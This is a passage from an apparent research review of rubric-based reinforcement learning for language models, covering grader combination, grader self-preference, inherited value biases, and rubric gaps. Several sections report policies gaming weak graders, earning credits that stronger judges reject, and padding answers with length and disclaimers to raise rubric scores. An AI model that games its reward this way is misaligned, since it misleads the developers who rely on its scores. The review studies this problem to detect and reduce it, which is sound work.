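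The policies could score well with shorter responses. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised its score on the 1,000 prompts from 0.296 to 0.314, though probably in part because fewer responses were cut off. Whoever adds such a penalty makes a trade-off that the rubrics had left to the grader.

### Combining two graders

Liu and colleagues next asked whether two graders could provide a better reward than one. Their method, RaRE, weights each grader by its confidence and then drops the responses on which the graders differ most.

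Confidence comes from the probabilities behind a mark. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a grader that returns a 4 may have given 4 a probability of 0.99 or only 0.40. Let $p_j(k)$ be the probability that grader $j$ assigns to mark $k$, from 1 to 5, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. The method computes an expected mark $E_j$, a variance $V_j$ and a confidence $c_j$:

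$$E_j=\sum_k k\,p_j(k), \qquad V_j=\sum_k (k-E_j)^2\,p_j(k), \qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

The reward is the confidence-weighted average of the expected marks, divided by 5:

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose two graders mark the response that says "ring the surgery". One assigns all its probability to a 4, so its confidence is 1. The other assigns equal probability to 2 and 4, which gives an expected mark of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The weighted mark is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 ≈ 3.67, and the reward is 0.73. A plain average would give a reward of 0.70.

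The method then measures disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest marks, divided by the largest possible gap:

$$d=\frac{\max_j E_j-\min_j E_j}{4}$$

In the example, $d$ is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. The threshold for the medical runs was 0.30, so the method keeps the response. If the second grader had been certain of a 2, $d$ would have been 0.50 and the method would have dropped it. The method drops a response by replacing its reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. The response's advantage under GRPO is then zero, so it doesn't push the policy in either direction.

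| Graders | How the marks were combined | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | plain average, disputed responses dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | confidence weighting, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

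The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek (0.307) did worse than DeepSeek alone (0.338). The full method (0.364) beat every individual grader, and it still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring. But the method alone doesn't account for its gain over the plain average, because the two results come from different pairs of graders, and Gemini was the weakest of the five. Gemini's API doesn't provide the probabilities that confidence weighting needs. On GPQA Diamond the full method reached 0.412, not significantly better than the best individual grader.

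It is also unclear why the method works. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting alone and dropping alone each did worse than either grader by itself, but combining the two techniques did better. Liu and colleagues think the techniques address different kinds of uncertainty, one within a grader and the other between graders. When they took the reward from GPT-4o-mini alone and used DeepSeek only to decide what to drop, the score rose from 33.9% to 34.2%, well within the margin of error.

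The threshold results also suggest that training runs differ by several points through chance. For Gemini and DeepSeek on the 1,000 prompts, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. If disputed responses simply add noise, removing a few of them shouldn't lower the score, so chance is a more likely explanation. The HealthBench intervals, about one point either way, don't appear to include variation between runs, since Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the science policies. Some of the 4.3-point spread between single graders could therefore be chance as well.

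### What happens to a disputed response

Liu and colleagues looked at the responses dropped in four further runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The method dropped 25.35% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher mark in 99.61% of those, so it was almost always the more lenient grader in these disputes.

One dropped response concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric requires a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the response 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini's score looks like a grader error, because the response plainly contradicts the criterion. Dropping the response kept the error out of training, but it also discarded DeepSeek's low score, so training did not discourage the policy from giving the bad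 advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could remove cases in which only one grader detects a safety problem.

Another response correctly identified the hormone motilin but never named the migrating motor complex, which a separate criterion required. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00 and DeepSeek 2.63. Liu and colleagues attribute both disputes to how strictly the graders applied explicit criteria, not to ambiguity in the rubric. The wording does seem unambiguous, but the graders saw no weights, so their instructions didn't specify how much to deduct for one missing criterion. The gap in scores may therefore come from discretion even if both graders noticed the omission.

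Dropping the responses that graders disagree about leaves the disagreement unresolved. If two graders always differ over "ring the surgery", every response containing the phrase is dropped, and the model being trained never learns from those responses whether to use it. Its use of the phrase then depends on its earlier behavior and on what it learns from undisputed responses. The rubric's author doesn't find out about the problem either, whereas the moderation system that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe returns disputed cases to its policy writers. Liu and colleagues tried to reuse dropped responses later in training but saw no improvement.

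The method also can't detect an interpretation of the rubric that both graders share, just as a majority vote can't remove a doubt that most graders share.

### Separate verdicts and the problem of skill

Graders have less room for judgment when they judge each criterion separately. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-32B, which had already received supervised training. Under the paper's rubric-writing instructions, each criterion was to test one thing and contain the details needed to check it. Graders were instructed to credit concepts instead of exact terms and to ignore length.

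| Training grader | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative prompts | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Policies trained with different graders scored less than two points apart on every benchmark. This is the best evidence here that detailed criteria and separate verdicts make the choice of grader less important. But the gains from training were also small. On creative prompts, the policy gained 5.1 points under Qwen3-235B and 3.2 under Sonnet 4.6, so the choice of grader still affected a good part of the improvement. Sonnet 4.6 also rewarded longer responses despite the instruction about length, and more of that policy's outputs reached the token limit. *QUBRIC* differs from the work of Liu and colleagues in policy,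 rubrics, graders and benchmarks, so we can't attribute the smaller spread to separate verdicts alone.

A large spread doesn't have to come from different values either. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same scientific rubrics with each of five graders that judged criteria separately. Four of the graders were probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a language model's internal activations whether a response meets a criterion. All four were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so they imitated one grader's reading of the rubrics. The fifth was an ordinary language model that wrote out its verdicts.

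| Training grader | Agreement with GPT-4o in a separate test (macro F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. The probe that agreed most closely with GPT-4o produced the worst trained policy, even though GPT-4o did the final scoring. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme reward, which left GRPO little variation within a group to learn from.

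This makes the results of Liu and colleagues harder to interpret. Their five graders may have had different priorities, but they probably also differed in accuracy and in how widely they spread their marks. Any of these differences could change the trained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues study skill more directly by comparing weak and strong training graders. Separating skill from values would require graders that are equally accurate on clear criteria and spread their marks equally, but resolve conflicts differently. The policies were also small (4 billion parameters in two experiments and 32 billion in the third), so the size of the effect in a frontier model is uncertain.

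### Graders that favour their own outputs

Tests without training show more about the graders' own biases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and one another's outputs. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or code passes a test. When a grader wrongly marks such a criterion as met, the mistake is always the grader's.

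A lenient grader will overrate its own outputs along with everyone else's, so Pombal and colleagues compare the two rates. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria failed by model $G$ that grader $J$ wrongly marks as met, and let $\mathcal{S}_J$ be the models from other families. The self-preference ratio is

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_J|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{S}_J}O(J,G)}$$

A grader that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 graders had ratios above 1, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it judged code correctly 97% of the time and rarely passed other models' failures. Its own mistakes might also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues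 grouped outputs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio fell but stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

HealthBench has no program to determine the correct verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large graders instead. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B scored its own responses almost 11 points higher than the majority did, and GPT-5 scored its own about 4.6 points higher. But both Llama 4 graders were harder on their own outputs than on other models', with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, and the Claude graders' ratios were slightly below 1.

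Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals, and on criteria that deduct points. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. This may be because loose criteria let a grader favour familiar writing without contradicting the rubric's wording. If so, some of the shift comes from the grader's discretion, but the majority vote can't show how much.

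Having five graders vote reduced the problem with code but didn't eliminate it. The ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The graders tended to make the same mistakes, which voting doesn't correct.

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make reward hacking worse, but they didn't train any policies. Since GRPO only compares responses within a group, self-preference affects training when it raises some of those responses' scores more than others'. If the grader marks up one response to the dizzy patient because it sounds more like the grader's own writing than the others do, the policy learns to imitate that style. This is plausible because, on code, graders favoured their own outputs mainly when they recognised them.

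### Leanings inherited from pretraining

A grader may also prefer certain values because of the model its developer built it on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave to every token in its vocabulary, so they didn't have to choose a few answers to test in advance.

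They then used word lists from psychology to compare two groups of values. Agency covers individual achievement and freedom, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". Across 27 positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), which psychologists usually call small to medium. On average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

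To find the source, Christian and colleagues examined language models from the two families, both before and after instruction training. The probabilities that these models gave to agency and communion words showed the same split. The researchers also compared the families across their whole shared vocabulary. If a Gemma model gives a token probability $p$ and a Llama model gives it $q$, the token's score is

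$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The difference in logarithms acts as the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. Weighting it by the average probability keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the list. With $p$ = 0.2 and $q$ = 0.6, the score is 0.4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.44. On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma and a Llama model.

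Finally, they trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Roughly 100,000 preferences from another dataset largely removed it. More data doesn't always remove the gap, though. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve part of the base model. A gap between models built on Qwen and those built on the other two families also remained after training on 100,000 preferences.

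This is good evidence that identical preference data can produce graders with different leanings. It is less direct evidence about rubrics, because these reward models scored one-word answers without any criteria. A preference between freedom and love has little room to affect how a grader applies a criterion such as "advises contacting the prescriber", but it has more with "supports the patient's decision", since a grader could credit either respect for her independence or an offer to involve her family.

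## Experiments on responses the rubric did not anticipate

A response to the dizzy patient could meet all four criteria and then add, "Until then, a daily glass of grapefruit juice will steady your pressure." This is bad advice, because grapefruit juice raises the level of some blood-pressure drugs in the body, but no criterion covers it. Under explicit aggregation, the grader returns its four verdicts and the response earns 14/14, because even a grader that recognises the danger has nowhere to record it. Under implicit aggregation, the grader decides whether the advice affects the score, so it could give the response 4 out of 10 because of the juice, or 10 because the response satisfies the rubric.

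Merits that a rubric doesn't list also go unrewarded. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds a needless remark about solubility in acid, another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues regard the second remark as a merit missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so adding a criterion to reward the remark would train the policy to make a false claim.

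The instructions for implicit aggregation may not settle how the grader should handle a gap in the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues told their grader to rate "overall quality" based on how well the response satisfies the rubric. Under that instruction, a grader could deduct marks for the juice because it lowers overall quality, or ignore it because the rubric doesn't cover it.

### Fixed sums and overall marks as rewards

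Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They report that implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, but they don't state the size of the gap in the text. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but potentially brittle. Compared with a grader that gives an overall mark without any rubric, implicit aggregation brought a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. In the smaller comparison on HealthBench prompts, policies scored 35.9% with implicit aggregation of rubrics written from reference answers, 31.7% when the grader compared each response with the reference answer, and 23.9% when the grader had no rubric.

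Implicit aggregation may have done better because the grader could penalise unlisted faults, but Gunjal and colleagues didn't check whether it ever did. The explicit version also depended on weights they set by hand, and poor weights would have lowered its performance. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained policies on HealthBench, so a policy that matched its scoring tendencies had an advantage.

Rezaei and colleagues later compared explicit aggregation with no rubric at all, so their results leave the original question open. Policies they trained on human-written rubrics beat policies trained on a grader's overall mark on all nine measures. On held-out everyday prompts, for example, the rubric-trained policies scored 61.0 and the others 58.8. This suggests that criteria work better than unlimited discretion, but the graders also differed (GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics and o3-mini gave the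 overall marks), so the rubrics may not account for the whole difference.

Listing more faults could help, but models seem to be bad at guessing which ones to list. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that foreseeing a policy's worst mistakes takes human experience. They also tried one general list for every prompt, with equal weights for correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. A criterion such as "contains no false information" covers the grapefruit juice, but the grader has to spot the falsehood unaided, and the penalty can't exceed that criterion's weight.

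### New credits that stronger graders reject

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways a rubric reward can rise without a matching improvement in the responses. The grader may award credit that the criteria don't support, or the criteria may omit something important. To study the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with model-written rubrics from RubricHub. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training grader and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one, and kept everything else the same within each domain. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same responses on the same criteria.

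Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the policy has just started to satisfy in the training grader's view. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training grader credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. With $w_k$ for the criterion's weight, the rate over all the test prompts is

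$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Suppose the training grader newly credits a response with contacting the prescriber (5 points), explaining the risk (3) and being brief (2), and the whole panel rejects the credit for contacting the prescriber. The rate is 50%, because the panel rejected 5 of the 10 newly credited points.

| Training grader | Domain | Agreement with the panel's majority on the untrained model's responses | New credits that the panel unanimously rejected |
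|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A grader that agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts can still overstate how much a model improves during training. Training makes responses more likely when they earn credit, including credit the grader shouldn't have given, so mistakes accumulate among the new credits. The share of new credits that are mistaken can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if mistakes don't become more common.

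The panel's scores support this. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end. The policy's HealthBench score also rose and then fell, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Repeating the weak-grader run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced much the same increase in rejected credits, so the problem wasn't limited to the small policy.

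Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 in macro F1, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for GPT-4o-mini in the two domains. The strong training grader scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel on this test. Experts might therefore side with the training grader on some of the 15% to 21% of its new credits in medicine that the panel rejects. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is much stronger, because it agreed less with the experts and the policy it trained got worse on HealthBench.

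### Mistakes and defensible readings

To find out why the training graders gave the rejected credits, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe 53,447 cases in one sentence each and a smaller model sort the descriptions. They arrived at three types of failure. "Partial compound" (36.0%) means the grader gives credit when the response meets only part of a criterion. "Implicit-as-explicit" (34.6%) means it treats something unstated as if the response had said it. "Imprecise verification" (29.4%) means it accepts a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The table divides these types further. Its examples are invented, and its last column applies the distinction between error and discretion, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues count every case as a failure.

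| Type and subtype | Share | Criterion, and what the response does | Could the text permit the credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: one part missing | 32.9% | Says to contact the prescriber and how soon; gives no time | No |
| Partial compound: too few items | about 3% | Names at least three warning signs; names two | No |
| Implicit-as-explicit: support missing | 16.6% | Explains why stopping suddenly is risky; only says that it is | No |
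| Implicit-as-explicit: content inferred | 17.9% | Advises contacting the prescriber; "don't decide this on your own" | Sometimes |
| Imprecise verification: related concept | about 8% | Advises contacting the prescriber; "ring the surgery" | Often |
| Imprecise verification: same topic only | 21.1% | Advises contacting the prescriber; says that doctors prescribe several such tablets | No |

Passing a response that meets only part of a compound criterion is an error because the study's grading instructions told every grader to require all parts. The instructions also said that a list after "such as" only gives examples, so graders had no basis for treating required items as examples. Inferred content is harder to classify. "Don't decide this on your own" doesn't state that the patient should contact the prescriber, but it might count as advising her to do so. The verdict depends on whether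 the criterion says "states" or "advises", and on how broadly the reader interprets "advises".

Defensible readings could therefore account for some of the roughly 26% of cases in the "sometimes" and "often" rows. The study doesn't show how many, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to explain why the grader "was fooled" and had no category for a criterion that permits both verdicts. GPT-5.4 had also been a member of the panel whose rejections it was explaining.

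The weak grader produced about seven times as many rejected credits as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the strong grader's rejected credits were also mostly errors. If a better grader mainly eliminated errors and left defensible readings, the types that can include such readings should have made up a larger share of the strong grader's cases. However, the sorting into types may be too coarse to reveal a difference.

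### A stopping signal that needs no panel

The panel needs three calls to expensive models for every response it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write without it. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and collect ten responses to each prompt. For each response they compute the average log-probability per token, first with the rubric in view ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and then with only the user's question ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference:

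$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A $\Delta$ nearer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write responses that meet the rubric's criteria when given only the question.

In each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of the reward's peak. Under the weak grader, a developer could have seen from the gap, but not from the training reward, that it was time to stop. Longer responses don't explain the result, because length grew most under the weak grader, where the gap stopped closing.

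The comparison also shows that the untrained model could already satisfy much of the rubric when it was shown the medical criteria. Its panel reward was then 0.75, about twice the highest reward the policy reached without them in the weak-grader run. Training under a rubric therefore partly teaches the policy to guess what the rubric's author wanted.

A policy could close the gap completely and still have faults that no criterion mentions. The gap kept closing until the end of both strong-grader runs, but in those runs too, graders without a rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

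### Higher rubric scores and lower overall ratings

In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel compared responses from the trained and untrained models on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Grader error is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, because the same three strong graders produced both results.

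Without the rubrics, the graders scored five qualities from 1 to 7 and gave an overall mark. The table shows their average scores before and after training, on prompts like those used in training and on HealthBench prompts.

| | Training-type prompts, before | After | HealthBench prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
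| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 | 2,067 | 3,444 |

The responses became more complete and far longer. The overall mark in medicine fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but by only about 1 point with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Even in the best of the four runs, science with gpt-oss-120b, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model before training.

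These overall marks aren't ground truth. A grader without a rubric has the most discretion, and Mahmoud and colleagues told theirs to weigh the factors "as you see fit". They also steered it by telling it to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This trade-off rule works against the kind of response that rubric training produced. No physician judged the pairs. On HealthBench's own criteria, which physicians wrote, the trained policy's score rose by about half.

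A test by Rezaei and colleagues suggests how much such instructions could matter. They also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained it on human-written rubrics, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the trained model with the original without using a rubric. The trained model won 62.2% of the comparisons on everyday prompts, against 39.0% for the untrained model under the same procedure. They told the grader to value depth and level of detail and to ignore length. The two studies also differed in rubrics, topics, graders and length of training, so something other than the instructions may have reversed the preference. Still, anyone who treats rubric-free grading as the true measure of quality needs to specify the grader's prompt.

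### Why rubrics may reward padding

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the response to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A rubric author can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the policy's satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind of criterion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

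*Rubric Dropout* prints an extreme example, also from RubricHub, for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The answer is a range of years, and one criterion asks for a brief, direct statement. Others require a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of two technical names for the injury. A parent would probably prefer an answer that fails most of these other requirements.

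The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that satisfying the "contains something" criteria correlated with greater length (0.53) and with more incorrect claims (0.20). It did not correlate with the proportion of claims that were incorrect, so the responses apparently contained more errors because they contained more claims. But many things change together during training, and nobody varied the balance of the rubric while holding the rest constant. Each configuration also had only one training run. HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, at 76.1% to 22.5%, and the overall mark fell less on its prompts. That fits the explanation, but the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's criteria, and HealthBench's prompts differ in other ways. A direct test would train one policy on the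 original rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more weight on correctness and restraint.

### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues try to fill gaps in the rubric during training, as the policy's responses expose them. At each training step, their method takes eight responses to a prompt from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs to find differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and signs that a response is exploiting a loophole. It turns these into new criteria with positive weights. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini grades all the responses on the longer list.

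Their argument for doing this is a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, of which the rubric lists only some. With $g_U$ for the training update under the true reward, $g_R$ for the update under the rubric and $w_I$ for the weights of the unlisted criteria,

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

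The square root measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The last factor is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding one of them lowers the bound on the error. The bound assumes that the new criterion belongs to the true set and has the right weight, so it does not cover a criterion that o3-mini should not have added, such as one rewarding the claim about limewater.

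The first three columns show results from training on everyday prompts, and the last shows results from training on expert science and maths prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use graders to compare responses to general requests. The length-controlled score adjusts for graders' bias toward long answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
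| None (untrained) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus one fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (one step earlier) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |

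Adding new criteria drawn from comparing pairs of responses raised the AlpacaEval score by as much as 8.6 points over human rubrics alone, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points after adjusting for length, so much of the unadjusted gain may come from longer responses. On the adjusted measure, the fixed general list did about as well as the weaker of the two pairwise versions. Comparing pairs does seem better than drawing new criteria from one response at a time, which did worse than human rubrics alone on two of the four scores in the table.

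When this method adds criteria, o3-mini decides which differences between two responses matter, which response is better on each, and how many points each difference is worth. One chemist asked for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal, a chemical already in the lab. The human-written rubric required glyoxal as the starting material, but o3-mini added a criterion that allowed another starting material if the response gave a strong economic or safety reason. That exception may be sensible, but it changes the human author's decision as well as filling a gap.

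The human-written criteria followed a rule that each should be objective and test one thing, but many of the added criteria are broader. One asks for a "concise and focused" response that gives only the necessary steps and hazard information, which would penalise some padding but leaves GPT-4.1-mini to decide what is necessary. Such a criterion covers something the rubric had omitted, but it produces borderline verdicts. The additions also depend on what the policy wrote at that step, so the standard shifts during training, and a developer would have to read thousands of rubrics to review it.

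### Refining rubrics on strong responses

In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, the search for missing criteria happens before training and uses responses from stronger models. The reason lies in how this kind of training redistributes probability. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the ideal trained policy is

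$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a response with reward 1.0 relative to one with reward 0.5 by $e^5$, about 148. This shifts probability towards the highest-scoring responses, so errors in ranking those responses do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly can come close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the starting model. The grapefruit-juice response scored 14/14, which puts it among the responses where ranking errors are most harmful.

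Their method has GPT-4.1 write a rubric, uses it to score a pool of responses and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes the two and revises the rubric to reflect it, and the process can repeat. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. On medical prompts, the resulting model's win rate against the post-trained Qwen3-8B rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with rubrics refined on several pairs of responses from a varied set of strong models. On finance prompts it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. Refining on a single pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, raised the win rate by less than two points in each domain.

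GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, revised them and judged these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the judge's preferences would match those behind the rubrics. The win rates show that refined rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences more fully, but not that those preferences are right. Benchmarks with expert-written criteria give more independent support. HealthBench scores rose from 30.0% to 35.1%, and scores on a finance benchmark rose from 26.9% to 30.2%.

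GPT-4.1 can find only the gaps that the responses in the pool reveal. If two strong models both leave out the juice, their responses would not prompt GPT-4.1 to add a criterion against it, even if the policy being trained had started recommending it. But the refined rubrics are finished before training begins, so a person could review them first.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* uses the rubric as written but leaves out a random share of its criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion is therefore rewarded only some of the time. GPT-4o-mini was the grader during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger grader used as a check on separate benchmarks. The figures below are Sonnet's scores for policies based on Qwen3-8B.

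| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | Average late in training | ResearchQA, best | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. It hardly changed the best score on HealthBench-Hard and raised it by about two points on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a policy that scored 67.5 on ResearchQA, well above the late average of either dropout run, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the late HealthBench-Hard average to 27.7, slightly below the ordinary run's.

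The smaller gains may be chance. Most settings had one training run, but the study repeated 50% dropout on medical prompts with a four-billion-parameter policy. One run had a late average of 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains from a variant that drops near-duplicate criteria together may also be chance. If a rubric states a requirement twice, 50% dropout removes both copies a quarter of the time when criteria are dropped independently, and half the time when the copies are dropped together. The variant beat ordinary dropout in the reported comparison for every model size and domain. But in the repeated setting, that comparison used the weaker ordinary dropout run, and the variant scored slightly below the stronger one.

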